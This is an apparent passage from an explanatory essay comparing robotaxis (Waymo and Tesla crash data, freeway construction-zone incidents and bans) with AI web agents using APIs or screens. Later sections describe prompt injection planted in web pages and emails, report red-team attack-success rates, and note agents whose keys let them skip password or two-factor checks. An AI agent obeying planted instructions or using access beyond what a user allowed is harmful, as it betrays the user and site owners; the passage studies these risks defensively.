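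He argued mainly that cars that are safe only on improved roads might be 1 per cent as useful as cars that can go almost anywhere, and save 1 per cent as many lives. Their makers would also have to wait for every local government to repaint its lanes, whereas competing companies could improve their software and use it everywhere they operate.

The slow progress in both countries supports Templeton on this point. But neither a map nor a better camera on the car can reveal a pedestrian behind a lorry. A reader suggested that a connected traffic light might let automated cars use a street where the evening sun blinds their cameras. Templeton conceded that cities could fix such rare problems, as long as cars managed the other 99 per cent alone. Li, who argues from the opposite side, also describes roadside help as a further development of capable cars rather than a rival to them. The two now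 disagree little in principle, but whether the extra safety is worth the money is still an open question.

In Mind Matters' *Self-driving Cars Need Virtual Rails*, software engineer Jonathan Bartlett proposes much bigger changes to roads. Driverless cars would have their own roads or lanes, with beacons in the surface, an up-to-date public map, special traffic laws and tests that each model must pass. Drivers would hand over control on the entrance ramp. If they weren't ready to take it back at the end, the car would park itself at a rest stop. Apart from the public map, this is close to the automated highway of the 1990s, and authorities would again have to pay for lanes that few cars could use. Robotaxis now carry passengers on ordinary streets, although Bartlett thought that relying on AI instead of special roads was "doomed to failure".

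In Mind Matters' *Virtual Railroads and West Virginia Back Roads*, William Dembski objects to what his colleague Robert Marks calls a "virtual railroad". He worries that governments would ban human drivers from the converted roads and ban everyone from driving on back roads that machines couldn't handle. He would rather engineers built cars that could cope with existing roads. His objection has less force against V2X, which sends information to cars without closing the road to anyone.

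### Outages, false messages and upkeep

When a roadside unit fails, every car that relies on it is affected. Suppose each unit works 99 per cent of the time and the units fail independently. On a trip past 20 of them, the chance that all are working is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one trip in five includes at least one failed unit. A car's software must therefore treat a missing signal as a lack of information. If it took a missing signal to mean that nobody was behind the lorry, and the car drove past faster as a result, an outage would make the car more dangerous than one with no radio.

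False messages from roadside equipment are hard to deal with. The American plan calls for devices to sign their messages with digital credentials. A valid signature is good evidence that a message came from an approved device and wasn't altered on the way, but the message can still be wrong. For example, a misaligned roadside camera may cause its unit to send every passing car a signed report that puts a pedestrian in the wrong place. A car can check reports against its own sensors, but not when the pedestrian is out of sight, which is when it most needs the report. If cars braked hard for every unconfirmed warning, a faulty or hacked unit could cause rear-end collisions. China published five standards on roadside computing, data and security in November 2026, including one on certificates for the radios in cars, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. They take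 effect in February 2027.

Roadside equipment also has to be maintained after it is installed. Wu Junxian, who runs a company that handles V2X data in Shanghai, told 拾元 that a medium-sized pilot costs tens of millions of yuan a year to operate and maintain, and that carmakers are reluctant to subscribe. 宋 (2026) reports in *车路云协同* that a university team visiting Beijing's test zone found that the high cost of maintaining outdoor devices was holding back expansion. In the United States, the states, tribes and local governments that run the roads are responsible for upkeep, and the federal plan acknowledges that some of them lack the money or expertise.

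## Robotaxis: mapped service areas and driving anywhere

Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers on ordinary American streets in cars with nobody at the wheel. Neither company waited for roadside equipment or changed the streets, but they differ in how much they prepare for each area. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, makes a detailed map of an area before carrying passengers there. Tesla wants its software to drive anywhere without such a map, using cameras and learned behaviour.

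Waymo's map is a kind of legible environment that exists only in software. Waymo can make and update it without asking the road's owner, and Waymo itself benefits, so it avoids the deadlock that has held back roadside radio.

### From sensing to action

Before Waymo opens a service, its staff drive the streets in cars fitted with sensors. Software turns the recordings into a three-dimensional map of the lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights, and adds rules such as which lanes allow left turns. A robotaxi then finds its position much as a warehouse AMR does, by comparing its laser scan with the stored map.

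The car carries cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras can read signs and colours but do badly in glare. Lidar sends out its own pulses of light and times the echoes, so if a pulse returns after 200 nanoseconds, it has travelled 60 metres and the object is 30 metres away. Radar measures speed directly and works in fog. If each type of sensor missed one pedestrian in a thousand, and the misses were independent, all three would miss the same pedestrian only once in a billion. The misses aren't fully independent, because heavy rain affects all three types, but some problems affect only one, as when low sun blinds the cameras.

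Software combines these readings into a picture of the nearby road users and predicts several possible paths for each. It chooses a path for the car that stays clear of them, converts that path into steering and braking, and repeats the process many times a second. If the software can't find an acceptable path, the car slows down or stops and sends a request for help to Waymo's remote staff, who might tell it which lane is open.

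Waymo applies its restrictions before a trip begins. The app rejects destinations outside the service area, and the route planner uses only roads that Waymo has approved. Waymo can therefore stop all freeway service without modifying the cars.

Tesla's robotaxis have cameras around the car but no lidar. A neural network receives the video and a route from an ordinary navigation map, and produces the path the car should follow. Tesla trained the network largely on video from its customers' cars, so it learned from examples of driving instead of a rule for each situation. Without lidar, the network has to judge distance from images. A 1.2-metre child 10 metres away looks as tall in the picture as a 1.8-metre adult 15 metres away, so the network must rely on other clues, such as body shape and where the feet meet the road.

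A car like this could in principle drive in a town that nobody at Tesla has seen, but engineers have less to check it against. Waymo can compare a distance that a network estimated from images with a laser measurement. A guard on a Tesla would have to use the same cameras as the driving software. Bloomfield and Rushby identified this weakness in guards that share their data with the system they check.

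The difference between the companies is one of degree. Waymo's cars also rely mostly on neural networks, and they must handle cyclists, double-parked vans and anything else that isn't on the map. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon start driving without a specialist at the wheel in four more cities at once, which suggests that its software needs fairly little adapting to new streets. Tesla, meanwhile, limits its robotaxis to areas it draws on a map.

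### Services in late 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). It operates in 13 areas of the United States and had offered freeway trips in five of them until November, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver, as cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The service areas of the 12 largest fleets on the list total about 3,900 square kilometres, which is roughly 0.04 per cent of the country's land but accounts for a far larger share of its taxi trips.

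People still help the cars remotely. In California, Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or once every 206 miles, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that this made the cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous. The data don't show how many of the stops were dangerous. A car that waits for advice behind a badly parked lorry is a nuisance, but waiting is a sensible response to a situation it can't handle alone.

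Bad weather still interrupts the service. Waymo suspended its robotaxis in Atlanta after they had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Snow will be a newer test in Denver, where Waymo opened to riders in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

Tesla is smaller but growing quickly. It started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising each car. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

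On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included supervised driving. Even if all of it was unsupervised, the total is only about what Waymo drives in four weeks in California alone. Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, put Waymo's national weekly mileage at seven times Tesla's.

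Tesla's newest vehicle is the Cybercab, which has two seats and no pedals or steering wheel. It carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to introduce it in Miami on 10 December. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that 1,107 Cybercabs were registered in the state in late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them. Registrations are therefore a poor guide to the number in service.

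### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo has published the longest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of an expected 1,023. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

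The reductions vary a lot by type of crash:

| Injury crashes over the same distance | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of what remains, probably because a careful car can do little about the driver behind it.

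Waymo's method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) sorted the crashes from the first 56.7 million miles into 11 types. It found that Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and was not significantly worse in any crash type.

The size of the reduction depends on how Waymo estimates the human rate. The federal government requires Waymo to report every crash in which someone was allegedly hurt, whereas human drivers often don't report theirs. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

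Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This makes a big difference in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.86), but the reductions relative to the benchmark are 90 and 65 per cent.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides an independent check. The three researchers removed duplicates from federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, then read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of them had to agree, and they counted "maybe" cases against the robotaxis. This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million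 driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

Their human injury rate for San Francisco was 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark, because they used the whole urban area and made no correction for unreported crashes. But they applied a stricter test to Waymo's crashes, and still found that Waymo had 76 per cent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. Two quite different methods both show a large reduction, which is more convincing than either percentage alone.

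Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the latest cars. The age of the cars therefore doesn't fully explain Waymo's advantage.

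Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. On an earlier edition of its safety page, Waymo said it couldn't match the comparison by time of day, and late-night driving is riskier. If robotaxis drive late at night more than ordinary cars do, the comparison is a little unfair to them.

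The evidence is thinnest for the worst crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles it has driven there. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none.

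### Why nobody can compare Tesla

Tesla has to report its robotaxi crashes to the federal government too, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. Teoh and colleagues restricted their comparison to Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. Useful mileage data from Tesla would list driverless miles by city and month, separately from supervised miles, because a supervisor can prevent a crash that the car would have had alone.

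On streets like Waymo's, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles, but only about two serious ones. If all of Tesla's 10 million miles were driverless and on similar streets, they may therefore be enough to compare its injury-crash rate with that of human drivers, but not its serious-crash rate. Tesla would need about 14 million miles without a single serious crash to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles.

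Researchers can study the types of crashes without knowing the mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports on automated driving. This method doesn't show which company is safer, because a company with a larger share of rear-end collisions could be having more of them or fewer crashes of other types.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

The human benchmarks based on police reports exclude freeways, where Waymo had its most serious trouble with regulators in 2026. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing, but stopped them nationwide in May 2026 because its cars had been entering construction zones. The cars had driven past signs marking the ramps as closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In June,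 after more than a dozen incidents, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update, as Miller reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). Freeway trips gradually returned from late July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to get around police vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly to hold back the traffic behind them. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into places where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone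 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

These cars were inside their approved area. A boundary on a map can keep a car off a road, but an operational design domain also includes conditions, such as the road being open. The map can't show a closure that began after its last update, so the car has to detect the closure from signs, cones and flashing lights. If it doesn't, it leaves its domain without any signal to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby's requirement for a dependable way to detect the domain applies here.

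Three cars made the same mistake at one closure, which also shows a risk of running identical software. When one human driver misreads a sign, the next may well read it correctly, but cars running the same software tend to make the same errors. They can also share warnings once somebody notices the problem.

A narrower domain would certainly have prevented both November incidents, since cars that stay off freeways can't drive into freeway roadworks. But it can also mean fewer rides. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. The pause may not explain all of these changes, but if people who can't get a quick robotaxi drive themselves instead, closing the freeways could lead to more injuries elsewhere.

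Waymo could also have avoided just the stretches with roadworks, if someone had told it where they were. The log of roadworks that Andrew Ng and Brad Templeton favoured might have kept the three cars out of the Burlingame closure if the crew had kept the log up to date. It could not have helped with the traffic break, because police can start one at any moment.

Handling a traffic break or a closure that nobody has logged takes a more capable automated driver. Waymo tried to improve its driver with an update after May, but the November incidents show that the update was not enough. The state will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Until then, Waymo's current practice of testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel is sensible.

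### Widening the limits

Waymo usually opens a city in stages. At first, a specialist rides in the driver's seat. Next, the cars carry employees with no one in that seat. Waymo then admits people from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people from the list rode between February and August 2026, before Waymo opened the service to everyone. It planned driverless tests on the city's freeways as the last step before offering freeway rides to passengers.

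Regulators control some of these steps. In August 2026 California approved an expansion that raised the number of counties in Waymo's filings from five to 18. In late October Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

On city streets, the record mostly shows Waymo widening its limits after gathering evidence. The company published its mileage and crashes as it grew, and Teoh and colleagues found a reduction in crashes similar to those in earlier studies of smaller operations. They warn that the result may not hold where Waymo has yet to operate. Quartz (2026) notes that the data come only from urban roads Waymo had already mapped. Waymo's experience in Phoenix is some evidence of how it would perform in Tampa, but weaker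 evidence of how it would perform in a Denver snowstorm.

Freeways don't fit this pattern as well. A good record on streets with 25 mph limits is weak evidence of how the cars will handle closures at 65 mph, and Waymo published no comparable crash figures for freeways before offering rides on them to the public. It withdrew the service in May and brought it back gradually, but before it had solved the problem, and in November the state had to step in. The public record doesn't show whether commercial pressure hurried the return.

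Tesla also still restricts its robotaxis. Although it set out to build a car that could drive on every road, it has been adding one bounded area at a time, most recently some northern suburbs of Austin, and it kept supervisors in its cars for months. Waymo does roughly the same, and Tesla's approach suggests that it also finds a restricted area useful while its driving software is still improving.

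Tesla hasn't published the evidence that would justify each step, and its choice of boundaries doesn't inspire much confidence. In October it expanded its Houston area into the shape of a rocket, with 34 cars to cover it, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026). Every street in the area may be suitable, but a boundary based on test results would be unlikely to have that shape.

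## AI agents on the web: interfaces for programs or screens made for people

Waymo and Tesla can't rebuild the streets they drive on, but a shop can rebuild its own website. It can add an API so that programs such as AI agents can act through it, and leave the pages people use as they are. Without an API, an agent has to be a *screen-using agent*, which reads the pages and presses the buttons made for people.

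### Cancelling an order in two ways

Suppose a customer has ordered shoes (order 48213) and a coat (order 48231), and asks an agent to cancel the shoes. Through an API, the agent sends the shop a short request:

`cancel_order(order_id: 48213, reason: "changed_mind")`

The shop publishes a *schema* for this operation, which lists its fields and the values each can take. The order number must be a whole number, and the reason must be one of a few set phrases. Software can check the request against the schema and reject it if a field is missing or has the wrong type. The shop's server then looks up whether the order belongs to this customer and has already shipped. If the order passes, the server cancels it and returns its new status.

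With a screen, the agent starts from a screenshot or from the page's *DOM*, the tree of elements from which a browser draws the page. It has to find the list of orders, work out which "Manage" button belongs to the shoes, and click it. A box may then open with a "Cancel" button that closes the box and a "Continue" button that cancels the order. The agent then reads the next page to find out what happened. The pages it reads may also contain *prompt injection*, instructions planted in a product review, for example, to divert the agent from the customer's task.

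| Step | What software can verify through an API | What software can verify through a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the action | The operation is on the shop's published list | The click landed on a button, but its meaning depends on the page |
| Choosing the order | The number has the right form and belongs to the customer | The position of the click, from which someone must infer the order |
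| Before cancelling | The order's value, its shipping status and any rule about asking first | The same facts, if the software has read the page correctly |
| Afterwards | The status that the server returns for that order | The wording of the next page |

Clicks and API calls both reach the shop's server as requests, so the server's own rules apply to both. The API's advantage is that software on the customer's side can more easily check what the agent is about to do. For example, it can enforce the rule "Ask before cancelling anything worth more than $100" by looking up one number. If the agent uses a screen instead, the software first has to interpret the page, and might make the same mistake as the agent.

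Typed fields don't catch every mistake. If the agent mixes up the two order numbers, its request passes every check, because the customer also ordered the coat and it hasn't shipped. A confirmation that named the coat would give the customer a chance to notice. An API can also return planted text, for example in a product description. But an agent that can only list, track and cancel orders can't send the customer's address to a stranger, even if the text tells it to.

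### The case for building interfaces for agents

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should help design websites for agents instead of only training agents to use pages made for people. It criticizes both screenshots and the DOM as ways of presenting a page to an agent. A screenshot leaves out whatever isn't visible, such as the choices in a closed menu. The DOM includes those choices, but also a lot that only matters for drawing the page. It can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and AI companies charge for. At $2 per million tokens, an agent that read a million-token page at each of 20 steps would cost $40.

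Heavy use by agents can also slow a site down for people. Site owners respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out. As agents get better at solving them, owners make the puzzles harder, which shuts out some people too.

Existing APIs also usually offer far fewer actions than a website's pages do, and their owners limit how often a program may call them. Some agents use the internal APIs through which a site's pages communicate with its server. Such an API is less safe than the screen if the agent's key is powerful enough to let it skip a password prompt or two-factor check that would have stopped it on the page.

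Lù and colleagues propose an *agentic web interface*, designed for agents from the start. It would follow a common standard, keep people in control and guard against both malicious agents and malicious content. It would also send agents only the information they need, cost little to host and be easy for developers to maintain. A site might let an agent do more than its current API allows but less than a person can do on the page. For instance, the agent might have to ask before deleting an account, and might pay by card without ever seeing the card number. At busy times, agents would wait in a queue so that people wouldn't notice a slowdown.

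Agentic web interfaces differ from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 so that AI assistants could send requests to outside tools in a common format. MCP standardises the messages but lets each tool's developer choose the operations. For example, one code-hosting service's tool for reading a file may require an owner and a repository, while another's requires a project number. Agentic web interfaces would offer the same operations on different sites, so one set of checks could cover many of them.

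They would also keep track of what the agent is looking at. An agent that had listed white shoes in its user's size could ask the site to sort them by price. Lù and colleagues say that an agent using MCP would have to request the whole list again in the new order. A developer could avoid this by giving each list a reference number, but every developer would have to think of it separately.

### VOIX and the agent-first web

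Lù and colleagues deliberately offered no prototype, but *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents one, called VOIX. A developer adds two new kinds of tag to a page. A "tool" tag declares an action and its parameters, and a "context" tag describes the current state, such as a list of unfinished tasks. A browser extension passes these tags, and nothing else from the page, to the language model the user has chosen. The site never receives the user's conversation with the model.

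Sixteen developers, a few with no experience of building websites, tried VOIX at a three-day hackathon. All six teams produced working applications, including a drawing program and a fitness planner. The developers gave VOIX an average of 72.3 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where the industry average is 68. With only 16 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 64 to 80, so VOIX may be no more usable than average. The study suggests that developers can learn the system quickly, but three days is too short to show whether they would maintain it for years.

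Schultze and colleagues also timed 11 tasks in three of the applications. They compared VOIX with Comet, an AI browser from the company Perplexity, and with BrowserGym, a research framework that they ran with the small model GPT-5-mini. These are four of the results, in seconds:

| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a green triangle by 90° | 1.1 | 89.1 | Failed |
| Create a week's interval-training plan | 14.4 | 229.5 | 1,271 |
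| Start the first day of the plan | 1.1 | Failed | 26.3 |
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.9 |

The comparison favours VOIX because the hackathon teams had already equipped these applications with tools, and newer models would probably do better at using the screens. But much of the difference arises because a screen-using agent has to look at the page, act and look again, while an agent with the right tool can finish in one call.

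Developers have to build that tool, update it when the page changes, and decide how much it should do. A tool that copies a single click is easy to maintain but saves little time, while one that does a whole job is fast but may be useless to someone with a need the developer didn't foresee.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing access, payment and content across the whole web. Its main principle is that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. Each request would carry headers stating which agent sent it, on whose behalf and for what purpose. Sites would limit how fast agents could make requests instead of blocking all agents. A subscriber's agent would inherit the subscription, and agents would receive pages in a separate, leaner format.

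Site owners have had an economic reason to block AI systems. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler read 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Those crawlers collect pages in bulk. An agent may visit only to cancel one customer's order, but sites have no standard way to tell it from a crawler. The proposed headers would let honest agents state their purpose, and Bandara and colleagues want agent operators to sign the headers cryptographically. But as with signed messages from roadside units, a valid signature wouldn't prove that the stated purpose is true.

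### Which interfaces companies have adopted

Browser makers are testing a similar idea called WebMCP, which Google promotes and Microsoft helped to write. A page gives the browser a list of functions that an agent may use as tools, with a name, description and schema for each. The agent can then request the list and call a tool, and the page's own code carries out the action while the user watches. In a demonstration, Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, an agent that books an appointment by reading the page has to go through more than 40 elements. With WebMCP, it chooses from three tools, and the booking tool takes a date, time, name and email address.

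Google's Chrome team released an early preview of WebMCP in February 2026, according to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group. In June, Google (2026) invited websites to join a trial in Chrome 149. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* reports that, as of 5 November, Microsoft's Edge was running a trial, the Brave browser had experimental support and ChatGPT's desktop app had support with no qualification listed. The developers of Firefox and Safari were still discussing their positions.

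Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products. Yang and Hu (2026), in *The Agent in the Middle*, mention two interfaces specifically for shopping. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol connects ChatGPT with merchants' catalogues, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol covers finding products and checking out.

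WebMCP is still a draft from a community group at the W3C, the web's main standards body. Nabors (2026) pointed out in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* that, as of September, it was not yet on the W3C's standards track. The safeguards were also unfinished. Developers can label a tool as read-only, to help an agent determine when to ask permission, and can label its output as untrusted. These labels are only hints, so a careless or dishonest developer could label a tool read-only when it changes something. The draft named a function for pausing to ask the user but didn't yet define how it should work.

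Google (2026) acknowledges that owners of complex sites will probably have to rewrite some code, and that an agent can't discover a site's tools without visiting it. Coverage also depends on which tools owners choose to offer. In *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome team says it expects owners to add tools for "high-value workflows". A shop may well consider buying more valuable than cancelling and offer a tool only for buying. The customer with the unwanted shoes would then still need a screen-using agent.

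### What restricted interfaces give up

Yang and Hu measured how much protection a restricted interface provides and how it affects legitimate use. They tested whether a malicious user could still exploit 44 known security flaws, from 12 families of web applications, by giving instructions to an AI agent. They designed three kinds of interface based on the applications' normal uses, without looking at the flaws. They also counted how many of 50 legitimate workflows each interface supported and how often the agent completed them.

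| Interface | Flaws still exploitable | Legitimate workflows supported | Legitimate attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for each documented operation | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| A tool for each workflow, with limited fields | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| One query tool, which converts requests into a fixed set of actions | 39% | 46% | 41% |

Replacing the workflow tools with the query tool reduced exploitable flaws from 40 to 17, but also reduced supported workflows from 42 to 23. The choice of agent mattered much less. With the workflow tools, agents from three companies differed by at most 4.5 percentage points in the share of flaws they could exploit.

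Removing functions accounted for only part of the query tool's protection. Yang and Hu also compared the three interfaces on 21 workflows that all of them supported, which corresponded to 17 of the flaws. The query tool left 9 of these flaws exploitable, compared with 15 for the workflow tools and 16 for the individual operations. Most of this extra protection came from narrow fields that dropped the harmful part of a request, so Yang and Hu consider tighter limits on each field the most promising refinement to test. The shop, for example, might still let customers cancel but only accept a reason chosen from a list.

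The researchers built the interfaces themselves, so their percentages aren't estimates for sites in use. A restricted interface also doesn't fix the software behind it. Anyone using the ordinary website may still be able to reach a flaw that agents can't, so Yang and Hu want the server to check every request, whatever interface it came through.

### Planted instructions in text and on screens

An agent working for an honest customer can still encounter malicious content. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, the company put AI models through 72 scenarios, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data. The agent used tools that returned text in some tasks and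 operated a browser through screenshots in others.

OpenAI's models were more vulnerable in the browser tasks. Across both kinds of task, 5.83 per cent of attacks (42 of 720) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in its Auto-review mode, and 19.03 per cent (137) when it had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in Anthropic's auto mode. Without that safeguard, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 per cent.

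The test therefore doesn't show that screens are always much more dangerous than text. The Claude models showed hardly any difference between the two. OpenAI's models did show a difference, but the text and browser tasks differed in more than their interface, so some of it may come from the tasks themselves.

Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published the results, which is a reason for caution. But it didn't see the scenarios in advance, and the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which should have made the test harder for Claude, if anything. The test didn't include either company's own browser extension, so it didn't measure the safeguards built into them. The ten runs of each scenario aren't independent, and if only the 72 scenarios are counted, zero successful attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent.

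Other figures also suggest rapid improvement, though the methods differ. In late 2025 Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, and 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

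TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attacks typed directly into a chat with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time. The rate was 3.77 per cent for instructions in material that the agent had to process, such as web pages and emails. A tool that returns a customer's emails as text also exposes the agent to such instructions, so replacing a screen with an API doesn't remove the risk.

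### Why agents use screens anyway

A screen-using agent can work on a site whose owner has done nothing to prepare for it, which is a large advantage when most sites offer no suitable API. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, began with 1,000 users in August 2025 and used screenshots, page inspection and simulated input. When Google opened its WebMCP trial in June 2026, PPC Land noted that the extension didn't use tools that websites declared.

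Some website owners don't want agents at all. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because people were using Perplexity's browser, Comet, to shop on Amazon's site. Amazon won an injunction against the browser but lost it on appeal in August 2026, and the case continues. According to Nabors, the appeal court accepted that when a user directs the agent, the access belongs to the user. Nabors thinks Amazon wants to keep control of shopping because it sells advertising and promotes other products along the way. Shopify has welcomed agents, which makes sense because its customers are merchants who want to sell through as many channels as possible.

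Agents also perform well enough to be useful in both settings. In Yang and Hu's October 2026 tests, Claude Code completed 82 per cent of attempts at legitimate tasks using workflow tools. The tools supported only 84 per cent of the workflows, so it completed nearly everything they allowed. Comet, working through screens, completed 10 of the 11 tasks in the 2025 VOIX comparison, though some took minutes. A slow agent may still be worthwhile for a customer who would otherwise spend ten minutes looking for a cancellation page.

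An agent can use tools where a site offers them and use the screen elsewhere. Sites and agent developers therefore don't have to wait for each other, whereas carmakers and road authorities did with roadside radio. A shop can add a tool for a single page, and customers whose agents support it can benefit immediately. This makes gradual adoption more likely than it was on roads, but it also means people will probably keep giving their agents access to screens.

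### Identity, permission and undo

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, favours a strategy between these two. Developers would leave agents general, and other people would build systems around them to identify agents, control their interactions and help repair damage. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls these systems *agent infrastructure*. It compares training an agent to training a driver, and infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Traffic lights make driving safer without requiring every driver to follow the same route.

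The infrastructure would have three functions:

- **Attribution.** An agent could carry an ID linked to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The ID could also hold certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use.
- **Interaction.** A site could give agents a separate channel, and an oversight layer could let a user stop or change an action. Agents from different companies would also need common ways to communicate and make binding agreements.
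- **Response.** People and other agents could report incidents, and rollback systems could reverse an agent's mistakes.

If an agent cancelled the coat order by mistake, the shop could tell from the ID whose agent it was and whether that person had authorised it to cancel orders. An oversight layer could have asked the customer to confirm the cancellation first. If the shop waited half an hour before releasing the coat to other buyers, a rollback could restore the order. None of this would require the shop to predict every way an agent might misunderstand a page.

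Chan's *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure* describes these measures as a backup in case training fails to make agents behave well. An agent has to interact with other people's systems to do harm, so those people can limit the harm. For example, a scam would fail if everyone refused to deal with the agent attempting it.

An agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, and a communication protocol only if both sides use it, but a company can benefit from oversight and rollbacks straight away, even if nobody else has them. Chan and colleagues take no position on what to build first, but a company with limited money could reasonably start with those two.

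Rollbacks can restore a shop order, but they can't make a password secret again once an agent has disclosed it to a stranger. An agent that works quickly may also take many more actions before anyone notices its first mistake, and some of those actions may involve companies with no rollback system.

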